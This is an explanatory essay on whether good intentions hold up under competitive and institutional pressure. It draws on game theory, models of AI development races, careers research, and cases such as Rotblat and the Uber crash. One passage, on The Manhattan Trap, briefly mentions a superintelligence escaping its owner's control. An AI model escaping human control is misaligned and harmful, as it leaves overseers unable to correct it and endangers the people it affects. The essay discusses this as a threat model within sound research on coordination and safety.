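# Whether good intentions can prevent bad outcomes under competitive and institutional pressure

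## What the question asks, and how it can be tested

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, began work on the atomic bomb in Britain in 1939 because he wanted to deter Hitler from using one. He recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he wanted to have the bomb "in order that it should not be used". He resigned from the American bomb project at the end of 1944, once he learned that Germany had abandoned its own. The project continued, and in August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities.

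People who sincerely want to avoid a harm sometimes help to cause it. The question is how often pressure from rivals, employers, funders or careers leads them to do so, how that pressure works, and when one person's choice changes the result despite it. These are questions about causes, and answering them doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame. Economists, philosophers, psychologists, historians and accident investigators have each studied part of the problem, usually under different names, and writers on artificial intelligence took it up in the late 2010s.

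### Structure and agency

This literature contains two kinds of explanation. Structural explanations attribute an outcome to the positions people hold and the incentives and rules they face, regardless of who holds those positions. Agency explanations attribute it to the beliefs, character and decisions of particular people.

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated the difference in 1981 with a class of fifty students, an example that Haslanger (2015) takes up in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* Before the final exam, the teacher decides to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful paper, the best in the class, and gets the A. The quality of her paper explains why she got the A, but the teacher's decision explains why only one student did. If Mary had been ill that day, another student would have gotten the A and the grade distribution would have been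 the same.

The rule also changes the explanation of Mary's A. "She wrote an original and thoughtful paper" would be enough in an ordinary class, where ten students might earn an A that way. It isn't enough under the curve, because Bob may have written a thoughtful paper too, and Mary got the A because hers was better. If the teacher graded each paper on its own merits, the fifty grades could come out in 3<sup>50</sup> ways, or roughly 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The curve allows only about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup>, all with exactly one A.

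So the two explanations often answer different questions, and people who seem to disagree about a case may be asking different things. Haslanger notes that once we have found the structure that constrains people, we can also ask why it exists, and the answer may be that somebody chose it, as somebody chose the curve.

Sometimes, though, structure and individual choice are competing explanations of the same outcome. Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, treats them as causes that work together, with one or the other contributing more in different cases. Her example, also from Haslanger, is a factory worker named Jason whose shift starts at six. The city cancels the only bus that gets him there on time, he cannot afford another way to travel, and he loses his job. The cancelled route explains the loss, but if the bus had been running and Jason had chosen not to take it,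 his choice would explain it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, suggest asking whether the risk would have fallen much if one person had behaved differently. If so, there is a good case for explaining it by individual agency. Otherwise, they suggest focusing less on what triggered the event and more on the conditions behind it, as one might ask after an avalanche why the slope was so steep. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. An engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might well have prevented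 that death, but could hardly have changed the chance that some team under the same pressures would make a similar trade-off.

### How pressure works on people

The Uber engineers faced two sorts of pressure at once. Competitive pressure means that an actor who is slower or more careful than rivals loses money, rank or security. Institutional pressure comes from inside an organisation or a profession, through superiors, funding, careers, routines and standing. Either can produce a bad result in three ways, and a car repair garage can illustrate all three.

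Suppose a garage starts to pay its mechanics by the job. A mechanic who has always checked the brakes before handing back a car begins to skip the check on busy days. She wants her customers to be safe as much as ever, but the check now costs her money. This is an incentive effect, in which pressure changes what people do but not their aims. A colleague who refuses to skip the check earns less and quits in frustration, and a faster worker takes his place. The garage has become less careful even though no individual has changed. This is a selection effect, in which pressure changes who stays, who is promoted and which organisations survive. Then an apprentice arrives, sees that nobody checks the brakes, and after a year sincerely believes that the check is unnecessary. This is socialisation, in which pressure changes what people believe and want.

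The three look alike from outside, so telling them apart takes some care. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (2000) studied a switch from hourly wages to piece rates at Safelite, an American company that fits car windscreens. Output per worker rose by 44 percent. Much of the rise came from incentives, as the average worker produced more, but some came from selection, because the most productive workers became less likely to quit and easier to hire. Someone who compared only total output before and after the switch would have credited the whole gain to harder work.

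Selection and socialisation are just as easy to confuse. Many studies have found economics students less generous than others, but this could be because the courses make people selfish or because less generous people sign up for them. Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, followed donations to social programmes by students at the University of Washington. They found a selection effect among economics majors, but taking economics seemed to reduce giving among students majoring in other subjects. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, estimated the effect of four intermediate microeconomics courses and found no discernible change in students' self-interest. Neither result settles how ten years in a company affect a person, since that is a much greater exposure than a term of microeconomics.

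The distinction affects how the garage can be fixed. If the problem is an incentive effect, going back to hourly pay should bring the brake check back fairly quickly, since the mechanics wanted to do it all along. If the cause is selection or socialisation, going back to hourly pay may not be enough, because the staff would no longer care about the check.

### When everyone's best choice is bad for everyone

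Pressure is hardest to resist when each actor's caution depends on what the others do. For example, two firms developing the same machine can each spend another year testing it or release it now. The numbers in the table rank the results for each firm, with Firm A's number first and higher numbers being better.

| | Firm B tests | Firm B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
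| **Firm A releases now** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 5 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by releasing. A therefore does better to release whatever B does, and the same reasoning holds for B. Both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had tested.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised around 1950. The particular numbers are unimportant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) sets out, any four payoffs will do if they satisfy

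*T* > *R* > *P* > *S*,

where *T* is the temptation to release alone (5 here), *R* the reward when both test (3), *P* the punishment when both release (1), and *S* the "sucker" payoff for testing alone (0). The outcome in which both release is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing alone. The situation as a whole is a collective action problem: each actor's best choice, taken alone, leaves all of them worse off.

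The argument does not require the players to be selfish. Suppose the head of each firm cares only about the public and believes the public will be safer if her own firm sets the standard for the new machine. She may still rank the four results in this order, in which case her good intentions lead her to release early.

Good intentions can help only if they change how the heads rank the outcomes. If both heads would regret an untested release so much that releasing alone is worth only 2 to them, testing becomes the better reply to a rival who tests, because 3 beats 2, and both testing becomes an equilibrium. But both releasing is still an equilibrium, because 1 beats 0, so a conscientious firm that expects its rival to rush will rush too.

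In a technology race, rivals develop the same technology, each wanting to be first or afraid of being second. People often describe such races as prisoner's dilemmas. Whether a given race has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma is a factual question, and the participants may be wrong about the answer.

### Four questions to put to a case

The cases in the later sections range from bomb laboratories to software companies. To make them comparable, the same four questions go to each.

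1. Did the intention survive the pressure?
2. Did the person have slack?
3. Was the person replaceable?
4. Did the act have the effect intended?

An intention survives if the person still holds the aim and will still act on it when doing so requires a sacrifice. Neither the apprentice at the garage nor the mechanic on piece rates meets this standard, because he no longer sees the point of the check and she skips it.

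Slack is how much an actor can lose by being cautious and still survive. It can come from savings, a comfortable lead over rivals or another job to go back to. The management scholar Suzuki quotes an older definition for organisations, by Richard Cyert and James March, which is roughly the gap between what an organisation has and what it must pay out to hold its members together. Scott Alexander's blog post *Studies On Slack* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) gives the example of a researcher whose job comes up for review every year. If she started a long programme that might lead to a real discovery, she would be halfway through its first part at the review, while a colleague would have five fashionable papers. She cannot fix this alone, because a researcher who competes less hard loses, but a university can fix it by granting tenure. Slack often comes from a rule that binds all the competitors,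 and in such cases the structure helps people act on their conscience.

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if a person refused. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the example of a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the next candidate would have saved nine, so her taking the job saves one more life a week. The same subtraction applies to harm. If a chemist refuses to work on a poison and her replacement makes nine-tenths as much as she would have, her refusal reduces the amount made by a tenth.

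The remainder may not always be so small. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, partly retracted the idea in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) and apologised for having sometimes made it look simpler than it is. An employer may find nobody else at the same salary. The person offered the job is usually the best candidate, sometimes by a long way. A replacement also has to leave or pass up another job, which has its own effects. The true figure could be a tenth, a half or the whole, and it is very hard to know which, because it depends on what would have happened if someone else had been hired or the job had gone unfilled.

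The last question is about the effect, while the other three concern pressure: whether it changed the person's conduct, whether the person could bear the consequences of resisting it, and whether it would have produced a replacement if the person had refused. Rotblat told The Independent, a British newspaper, that he had not expected anyone to use the bomb without warning on a civilian population. He was wrong about what other people would do with his work, and a person can make that sort of mistake without any rivals or a superior to please. Because a failure of effect may be plain misjudgement, blaming competition for every good intention that ended badly would overstate its influence. One way to check is to ask whether the same act would have turned out badly without the rivals and bosses.

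Failing any one of the four conditions is enough to defeat the intention. Someone who stops caring will not act. Someone who acts without slack goes bankrupt or loses the job, and less careful people carry on. If a perfect substitute is waiting, refusing changes only who does the work. An act based on a false belief can do harm even when the other three conditions hold. If a person had a four in five chance of meeting each condition, and the chances were independent, all four would hold only about 41 percent of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because slack, for example, makes an intention easier to keep.

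### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method answers all four questions. A formal model can show what is possible, for example by proving that certain payoffs lead to a bad result even when every player means well. It cannot show that people have those payoffs or that they will play as the theory predicts. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, the pair did not settle into the equilibrium. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, correctly replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single one. The exchange shows why it is risky to draw conclusions about a real industry from a two-by-two payoff table.

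Philosophical argument is useful for exposing bad inferences, such as the step from "someone would have replaced me" to "I made no difference", but it cannot be used to measure how much difference the person made.

In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign people to more or less pressure, so differences in conduct cannot come from who signed up. This gives the cleanest evidence on whether good intentions survive pressure. But the pressure lasts only a few hours, the sums are usually small, and participants' livelihoods don't depend on what they do.

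Accident inquiries examine decisions made under real stakes. Investigators can often compel testimony and read the memos, so they can find out what people knew and feared before the event. But inquiries begin from disasters, so they leave out the launches that a nervous engineer stopped and the many occasions when the same pressure did no harm. Statistics across many firms or hospitals partly correct for this, though they seldom record what anyone intended. Surveys of researchers do cover intentions, but they mostly reach people who are still in the profession, and those who minded the pressure most may already have left or been pushed out.

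Historical evidence covers whole races from beginning to end, including some that the participants managed to limit. But there are few of them, none can be rerun with one person changed, and the testimony is often late. Rotblat was writing 40 years later when he explained in *Rotblat Account* why his colleagues had stayed. The newest evidence comes from frontier AI companies, which train AI models at or near the highest existing level of ability. Several of them wrote down their good intentions in advance, in charters and safety policies, so outsiders can compare their promises with their conduct. Such a comparison is rarely possible for private motives, such as those of a physicist in 1939. But the companies wrote much of the record themselves, and most of the consequences have not happened yet.

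## Mathematical models of races: when caution loses and when it holds

The two firms in the prisoner's dilemma could only test or release, and they were equally good at their work. Real rivals can be more or less careful, and one of them is usually ahead. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) includes both features. It describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, but it applies to any technology race in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

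### A race in which safety costs speed

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, because the other teams never finish.

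A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival wins safely, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival's safe win. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the runner-up lets it win, the runner-up can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. To win instead, the runner-up has to make up the lead by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its expected payoff. It gains nothing by undercutting the leader if

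*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing the race, and safety cannot exceed 1, so

*s*<sub>top</sub> = min(1, Δ/*e*).

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) states the same result: the winner's safety is Δ/*e* when the lead, Δ, is smaller than *e*, and 1 otherwise. With a lead of 0.2, the formula gives the following:

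| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

A lead is a form of slack, and enmity determines how much slack a team needs before it can afford to be safe.

Bova and colleagues used the model to assess a proposal called a windfall clause, in which firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits they make. If the winner keeps less, the losers have less to fear from losing. Suppose enmity is 1 and the firms pledge half the prize to causes whose success they mind only 40 percent as much as a disaster. By the paper's formula, the pledge reduces effective enmity to 0.625, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.32. However, a firm that made such large profits might also be powerful enough to break its promise.

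### The leader's good intentions and the runner-up's

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity and mentioned in a footnote that it could vary. The rest of this argument extends their model and is not in their paper. Let there be two teams, and let the leader's enmity be *e*<sub>1</sub> and the runner-up's *e*<sub>2</sub>. The condition above compares two results for the runner-up, so the only enmity in it is the runner-up's:

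*s*<sub>top</sub> = min(1, Δ/*e*<sub>2</sub>).

The leader's own enmity doesn't affect the outcome. Whatever level of safety the runner-up chooses, the leader can win with a higher one, so even a leader who doesn't mind losing prefers to win. If the lead is 0.2 and the runner-up's enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2 whether its own enmity is high or zero, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

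A well-meaning leader has one way out, which is to be willing to lose. If it could bind itself to full safety, the runner-up would only have to cut its own safety to just under 0.8 to win, and the chance of disaster would be about 20 percent instead of 80. A leader with an enmity below 0.75 would prefer this. But the commitment would be hard to keep. Once the runner-up had moved to 0.8, the leader could retake first place by giving up a little safety, and could truthfully tell itself that the world would be safer if it won. The runner-up would then cut again, and the two would work their way back down to 0.2.

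So in this model the pressure comes from being behind. In the laboratory study *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind also gave participants a continuing incentive to choose the unsafe option.

### What rivals know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less. The table shows the chances of disaster from their formulas when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

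| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous here. Teams that know nothing can only choose a level of safety that suits the average race, whereas two teams that know they are nearly level will drop almost all safety precautions. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the first column, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

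Adding teams also usually raises the risk, because the gap between first and second tends to shrink. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

### The stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma with two firms, lowering the temptation to release alone from 5 to 2 made testing the best reply to a rival that tests. Game theorists call the resulting game a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together but each can catch a hare alone. In the notation used for the prisoner's dilemma, the order of payoffs is now

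*R* > *T* ≥ *P* > *S*.

Mutual restraint is now the best result for both players, but mutual racing is still an equilibrium too, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

Let *p* be the probability Firm A assigns to Firm B testing. A's expected payoff is 3*p* from testing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from releasing, so A should test if *p* is greater than one half. If testing alone were ruinous, with a payoff of −4 instead of 0, *p* would have to be greater than five-sixths. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from releasing is 1 + 4*p*, which is greater than 3*p* for every value of *p*, so A should release however much it trusts B.

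It therefore matters which game a real race resembles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the usual case for racing to build human-level AI as a prisoner's dilemma between states, then disputes that case. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence would be a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a machine that strong would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A state that mainly wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should race only if it expects others to. This is a good reply to someone who holds that assumption, though a state confident of keeping control and avoiding war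 could still prefer winning to a world where nobody builds it.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that playing a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can make it more like a stag hunt, because a player who cheats in one round may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. They add that anything that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but less is required to solve a stag hunt.

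*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race, with racing carrying a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The original Oxford model never made a disaster worse than a hated rival's victory. This one allows it to be far worse, and finds four possible situations. When the cost of disaster is high enough, both states pause out of self-interest. When it is low, both race, especially if they are nearly level. In between, they may be in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does, or the leader may sensibly pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

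### When danger itself slows the race

Those games allow each side one decision, but real firms can speed up or slow down in response to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Otherwise, there is no danger. Pacing means both firms advance at speed *g*, so safety research keeps up without either firm stopping.

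A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's capability rises. The results are easiest to follow if the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur above the safe level, is a constant λ.

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium. The extra growth that the firms get by racing together is worth more to them than the danger costs.
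- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh worked through a case in the middle region, with an effective hazard of 0.9. Against a rival that always races, a firm slightly ahead gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. It therefore races, although both firms would do better if both paced. The middle region, where the firms have a trust problem, has a width of (1 − *g*)β. It widens with the harm that one firm's progress does to the other's profits, and disappears if there is no such harm.

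If safety research starts too far behind, the leader keeps racing despite a high hazard, even in the pacing equilibrium, because it would have to wait too long for safety to catch up.

The firms in this model fear a disaster only because it would end their profits. In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh observe that if firms also counted the losses to society, pacing would be easier to sustain and fewer conditions would lead both to always race. A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, illustrates this. At a hazard of 0.4, racing is the only equilibrium. If each firm always counted a social loss as large as its own lost profits, each would behave as if the hazard were 0.8, and pacing would also become an equilibrium. But both firms would have to count the social loss. If one ignored it, that firm would still race, and an equally advanced rival that counted it could not make the world safer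 by slowing down, because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh considered what happens when a firm's new models stay hidden for a time *L* before release. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. At low hazards, pacing is impossible even without a delay, and at high hazards it is possible with any delay. At intermediate hazards, it is possible only if the delay is short enough. Joint racing from a level start remains possible at any delay, though by a weaker test of equilibrium than the one used for the three regions. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could help by shortening the delay.

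### Stopping when rivals are hard to watch

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models when two firms will stop altogether. In the model, each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good, and the danger comes only from pushing the technology further. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and want to stop too.

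If the news takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. In the paper's worked example, with a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard of 1 per unit of time, racing forever becomes an equilibrium when the news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive. When it takes less, every equilibrium ends in a stop, although each firm would rather the other stopped first.

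Doubt about the rival's character does more damage than slow news. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. With an average delay of 2 units of time, the paper's formulas give these results:

- If each firm thinks the chance that its rival is reasonable is below about 9 percent, every equilibrium leads to disaster.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, reasonable firms may both stop immediately or may both race forever.
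- Above 17 percent, two reasonable firms are increasingly unlikely to race forever. At 50 percent, the chance is at most about 4 percent.

These thresholds are low because the example makes stopping together worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. A real firm might need much more trust to stop. But when trust is in the lowest range, two firms that are both willing to stop will still race to ruin, because neither believes the other would stop.

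Better monitoring can also backfire. When each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable, both can stop at once if news that the other has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, each is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so the joint stop fails. Below about 0.6, stopping together becomes possible again.

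This partly explains why Armstrong and colleagues found information harmful while Fudenberg and Koh mostly find it helpful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety once, so knowing that a rival is close can only make them more reckless. When firms can respond to each other, they can also use information to reward restraint. The effect also depends on what they learn, since a firm has reason to hurry if a rival is close behind but reason to stop if the rival has stopped.

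### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Competing firms may go too fast because each wants to win the prize before the others do, and because each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model of three AI companies. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable.

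| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies race** | 50% | 75% |
| **Speed does not affect who wins the prize** | 0.33% | 12% |
| **Each company counts all the danger from its own research** | 3.1% | 33% |
| **A common rule maximises the companies' joint payoff** | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing companies get through the period in 18 months, while the common rule would stretch it to 69. The risk is higher under racing because the companies compete for the prize and because they don't count all the danger from their own research. Removing the competition first lowers the risk from 75 percent to 12, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the companies already count all the danger from their research, the risk starts at 33 percent, and removing the competition closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The competition's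 share of the gap depends on the order because the two causes multiply each other's effects. Its average share over both orders is 65 percent.

As Gan says, these percentages are illustrations, not measurements. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, which more or less ensures that the contest explains a lot. The 75 percent risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a risk of 25 percent, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. Median risks in surveys of AI researchers are lower still, at 5 to 10 percent, and the model cannot reproduce the assumed racing speed when the risk is below about 12 percent. The sturdier finding is that neither reason alone can produce such a fast race in this model.

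The risk also rises with the number of companies, from 53 percent with two to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Gan calculated what happens if one of three companies slows to the pace of the common rule while the others do as they like. The other two slow as well, from 50 percent of their computing power to 35, rather than replacing the work the first gave up. The risk falls from 75 percent to 57, which is a large drop for one company to cause but only 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

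### How the results depend on the assumptions

All the models above treat payoffs as fixed. The leader's intentions did not matter in the Oxford model because nothing the leader did could change how the runner-up felt about losing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering this enmity (*e*) by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, so someone who cannot win the race safely might still be able to change it.

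The models also usually assume that safety research advances at a fixed speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this among its limits, along with its two identical players. Changing the speed can matter as much as changing the danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example with a constant hazard lowers the two boundaries from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.45, racing was the only equilibrium before the change, but universal racing is no longer an equilibrium after it. A conscientious engineer who can't persuade anyone to slow down could still help by speeding up the safety work.

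These models treat each company or state as a single actor that calculates its best move. They leave out institutional pressure, such as a board overruling a chief executive or an employee keeping quiet for fear of losing a job, so they cannot show whether a firm led by well-meaning people would act on their wishes. Evolutionary models relax the assumption that each actor calculates its best move. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers bear a cost and advance one step per round, while careless ones avoid the cost and advance faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a similar race in which teams split the market at each step in proportion to their speed. A team that doubles its speed by skipping precautions therefore takes two-thirds of the market when competing against one careful rival. Bova and colleagues report that firms in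 such models learn from one another and, without policy incentives, often ignore safety norms. Carelessness can therefore spread because it is profitable, even if no firm works out the equilibrium.

The models also assume that everyone agrees on the danger. If one firm thinks the hazard is 0.4 and another thinks it is 1.2, the first sees no reason to pace, however good its intentions. The more cautious firm then faces a rival that will race regardless. This is why Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the cost they perceive.

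Greater danger does not always make restraint easier. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if it continued afterwards, at a level set by how far the technology had advanced, firms would have a reason to stop only if further advances increased it. A severe but constant danger could not end the race, and raising the danger uniformly would prolong it, because firms already likely to be ruined have less to protect.

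Finally, a disaster in these models ruins the competitors themselves, but many real harms fall mostly on other people, such as passengers, patients or the neighbours of a factory. A firm that expects to survive the disaster has no selfish reason to slow down, however high the risk, unless liability or regulation gives it one. Otherwise, its restraint depends on conscience.

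## Arguments that structure decides, and arguments that people do

Models of races take the players' aims as given. In the essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander argued more bleakly that competition wears away every value that doesn't help people compete, whatever aims they began with. His examples include a lake with a thousand fish farms, each with a different owner. A farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month to run, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700.

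Then an owner named Steve switches his filter off. He earns $999 while the others earn $699, and some of them notice and do the same. Once 400 farms are polluting, Steve earns only $600, less than when everyone filtered, and the owners who still filter earn $300. They can all sign a pact to filter again, but the next person to break it will gain just as Steve did.

Extending Alexander's arithmetic a little shows what happens to the owners who never give in. Once more than 700 farms pollute, anyone who still filters loses money every month, while the polluters stay profitable until every farm pollutes. The conscientious owners go bankrupt and sell to people who don't filter, a selection effect that occurs however sincere the owners are.

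Alexander argued from cases like this that when people compete for one thing, such as profit or territory, somebody finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else. Those who refuse to do the same fall behind, and in the end everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination are among the things he listed as having held this process back, and he expected technology to erode several items on the list. He concluded that only a power above all the competitors could end the process for good, and he hoped it would be a superintelligent AI with human values.

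Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume entirely selfish behaviour, and that setting selfishness at 95 percent instead of 100 would change the outlook. The lake example is a rough test of this. Suppose an owner values each other farm's profits at 5 percent of his own. A filter saves all thousand farms $1 each, so it is worth about $51 to him, and he still won't pay $300 for it. He would have to value the others' profits at about 30 percent of his own to run the filter whatever they did. But 5 percent would be enough if the filter cost $50, so a little concern for others can change the result when the precaution is inexpensive.

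### Systems that nobody can fix alone

The owners on the lake know what they are doing, but *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes systems that do harm although hardly anyone in them is behaving badly. His main example is babies who need intravenous feeding. For decades the fat in the American formula came from soybean oil, and many of the babies developed liver damage. Yudkowsky quotes a small trial, from a popular book on nutrition, in which 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 on fish oil. Yet for years only one American hospital could supply the fish oil formula, and it could not legally sell the formula across state lines.

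Yudkowsky sorts the causes of institutional failures into three groups. The people who decide may not bear the consequences, a person who knows about the problem may be unable to prove it to those who could act, or everyone may be stuck in an equilibrium that is worse than one they could reach by moving together. For example, a researcher who ran a large trial to confirm a danger would get little credit, because prestigious journals prefer new discoveries, and those journals stay prestigious because universities hire people who publish in them. Reforming one part of this system does little if the others stay the same.

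He accepts that someone who can't reform medicine may still help one patient, and he describes treating his partner's winter depression with far more lamps than the usual therapy involves. But acting alone works only when the benefit doesn't depend on other people's cooperation. A company can't escape a race that way if its rivals' machines endanger it too.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe extended the argument to whole societies in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is, roughly, the view that technology follows its own path and society adapts to it. Many historians and sociologists reject this because they can usually find people arguing over designs and choosing among them. Dafoe answers that societies also compete. A country that rejects a powerful technology risks being conquered or impoverished by countries that adopt it. Societies therefore copy their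 rivals or lose to them, and over long periods the technologies that confer military and economic power spread, whether or not people want them.

Japan's history illustrates both the effect of competitive pressure and its limits. For more than two centuries after 1600, its rulers restricted firearms, though historians disagree about how far the country gave them up. They could do this safely because Japan was mostly at peace and few foreigners threatened it. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a few decades.

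Dafoe limits his claim mainly by scale. Competition may leave little room for choice over large regions and long periods, but a closer look at one invention or one decade shows plenty. His mechanism is therefore a weak guide to what three or four companies will do in the next five years. Competition takes time to eliminate cautious actors, and if the technology is dangerous enough, a decision made during that time may be irreversible.

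Zwetsloot and Dafoe applied structural thinking to shorter periods. Writers on AI usually divided its risks into accidents and misuse, and both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Their example was the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On a prominent but disputed account, this helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. The example fits neither category, because the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Similarly, if AI helped one state find another's hidden missile submarines, a government with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. For risks like these, Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked to regulation, shared norms and treaties.

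### "If I don't, someone worse will"

People often turn the structural argument into personal advice. If the work will go ahead no matter who does it, a well-meaning person seems to lose nothing by joining, and may do some good if someone reckless would otherwise take the job.

This inference needs more than it first appears to. Suppose a scientist's work on a weapon would do an amount of harm *h*, a replacement's work would do *r*, and the chance that a replacement appears is *q*. If her joining also encourages others and so adds an amount *x*, then joining does less harm than refusing only if

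*h* + *x* < *q* × *r*.

If the replacement would do a fifth more harm than she would, and *x* is zero, the chance of a replacement must be above 83 percent. If her example adds even a tenth of *h*, the chance must be above 92 percent. Good grounds for being that sure of a replacement are hard to find, though it is easy to feel sure.

A "worse" replacement can also mean either a less careful one, who may do more harm, or a less able one, like the chemist's, who does less. If the employer needs a year to find someone and another to train them, refusal also delays the work by two years, which may matter a great deal if a war ends or somebody invents a safeguard in the meantime.

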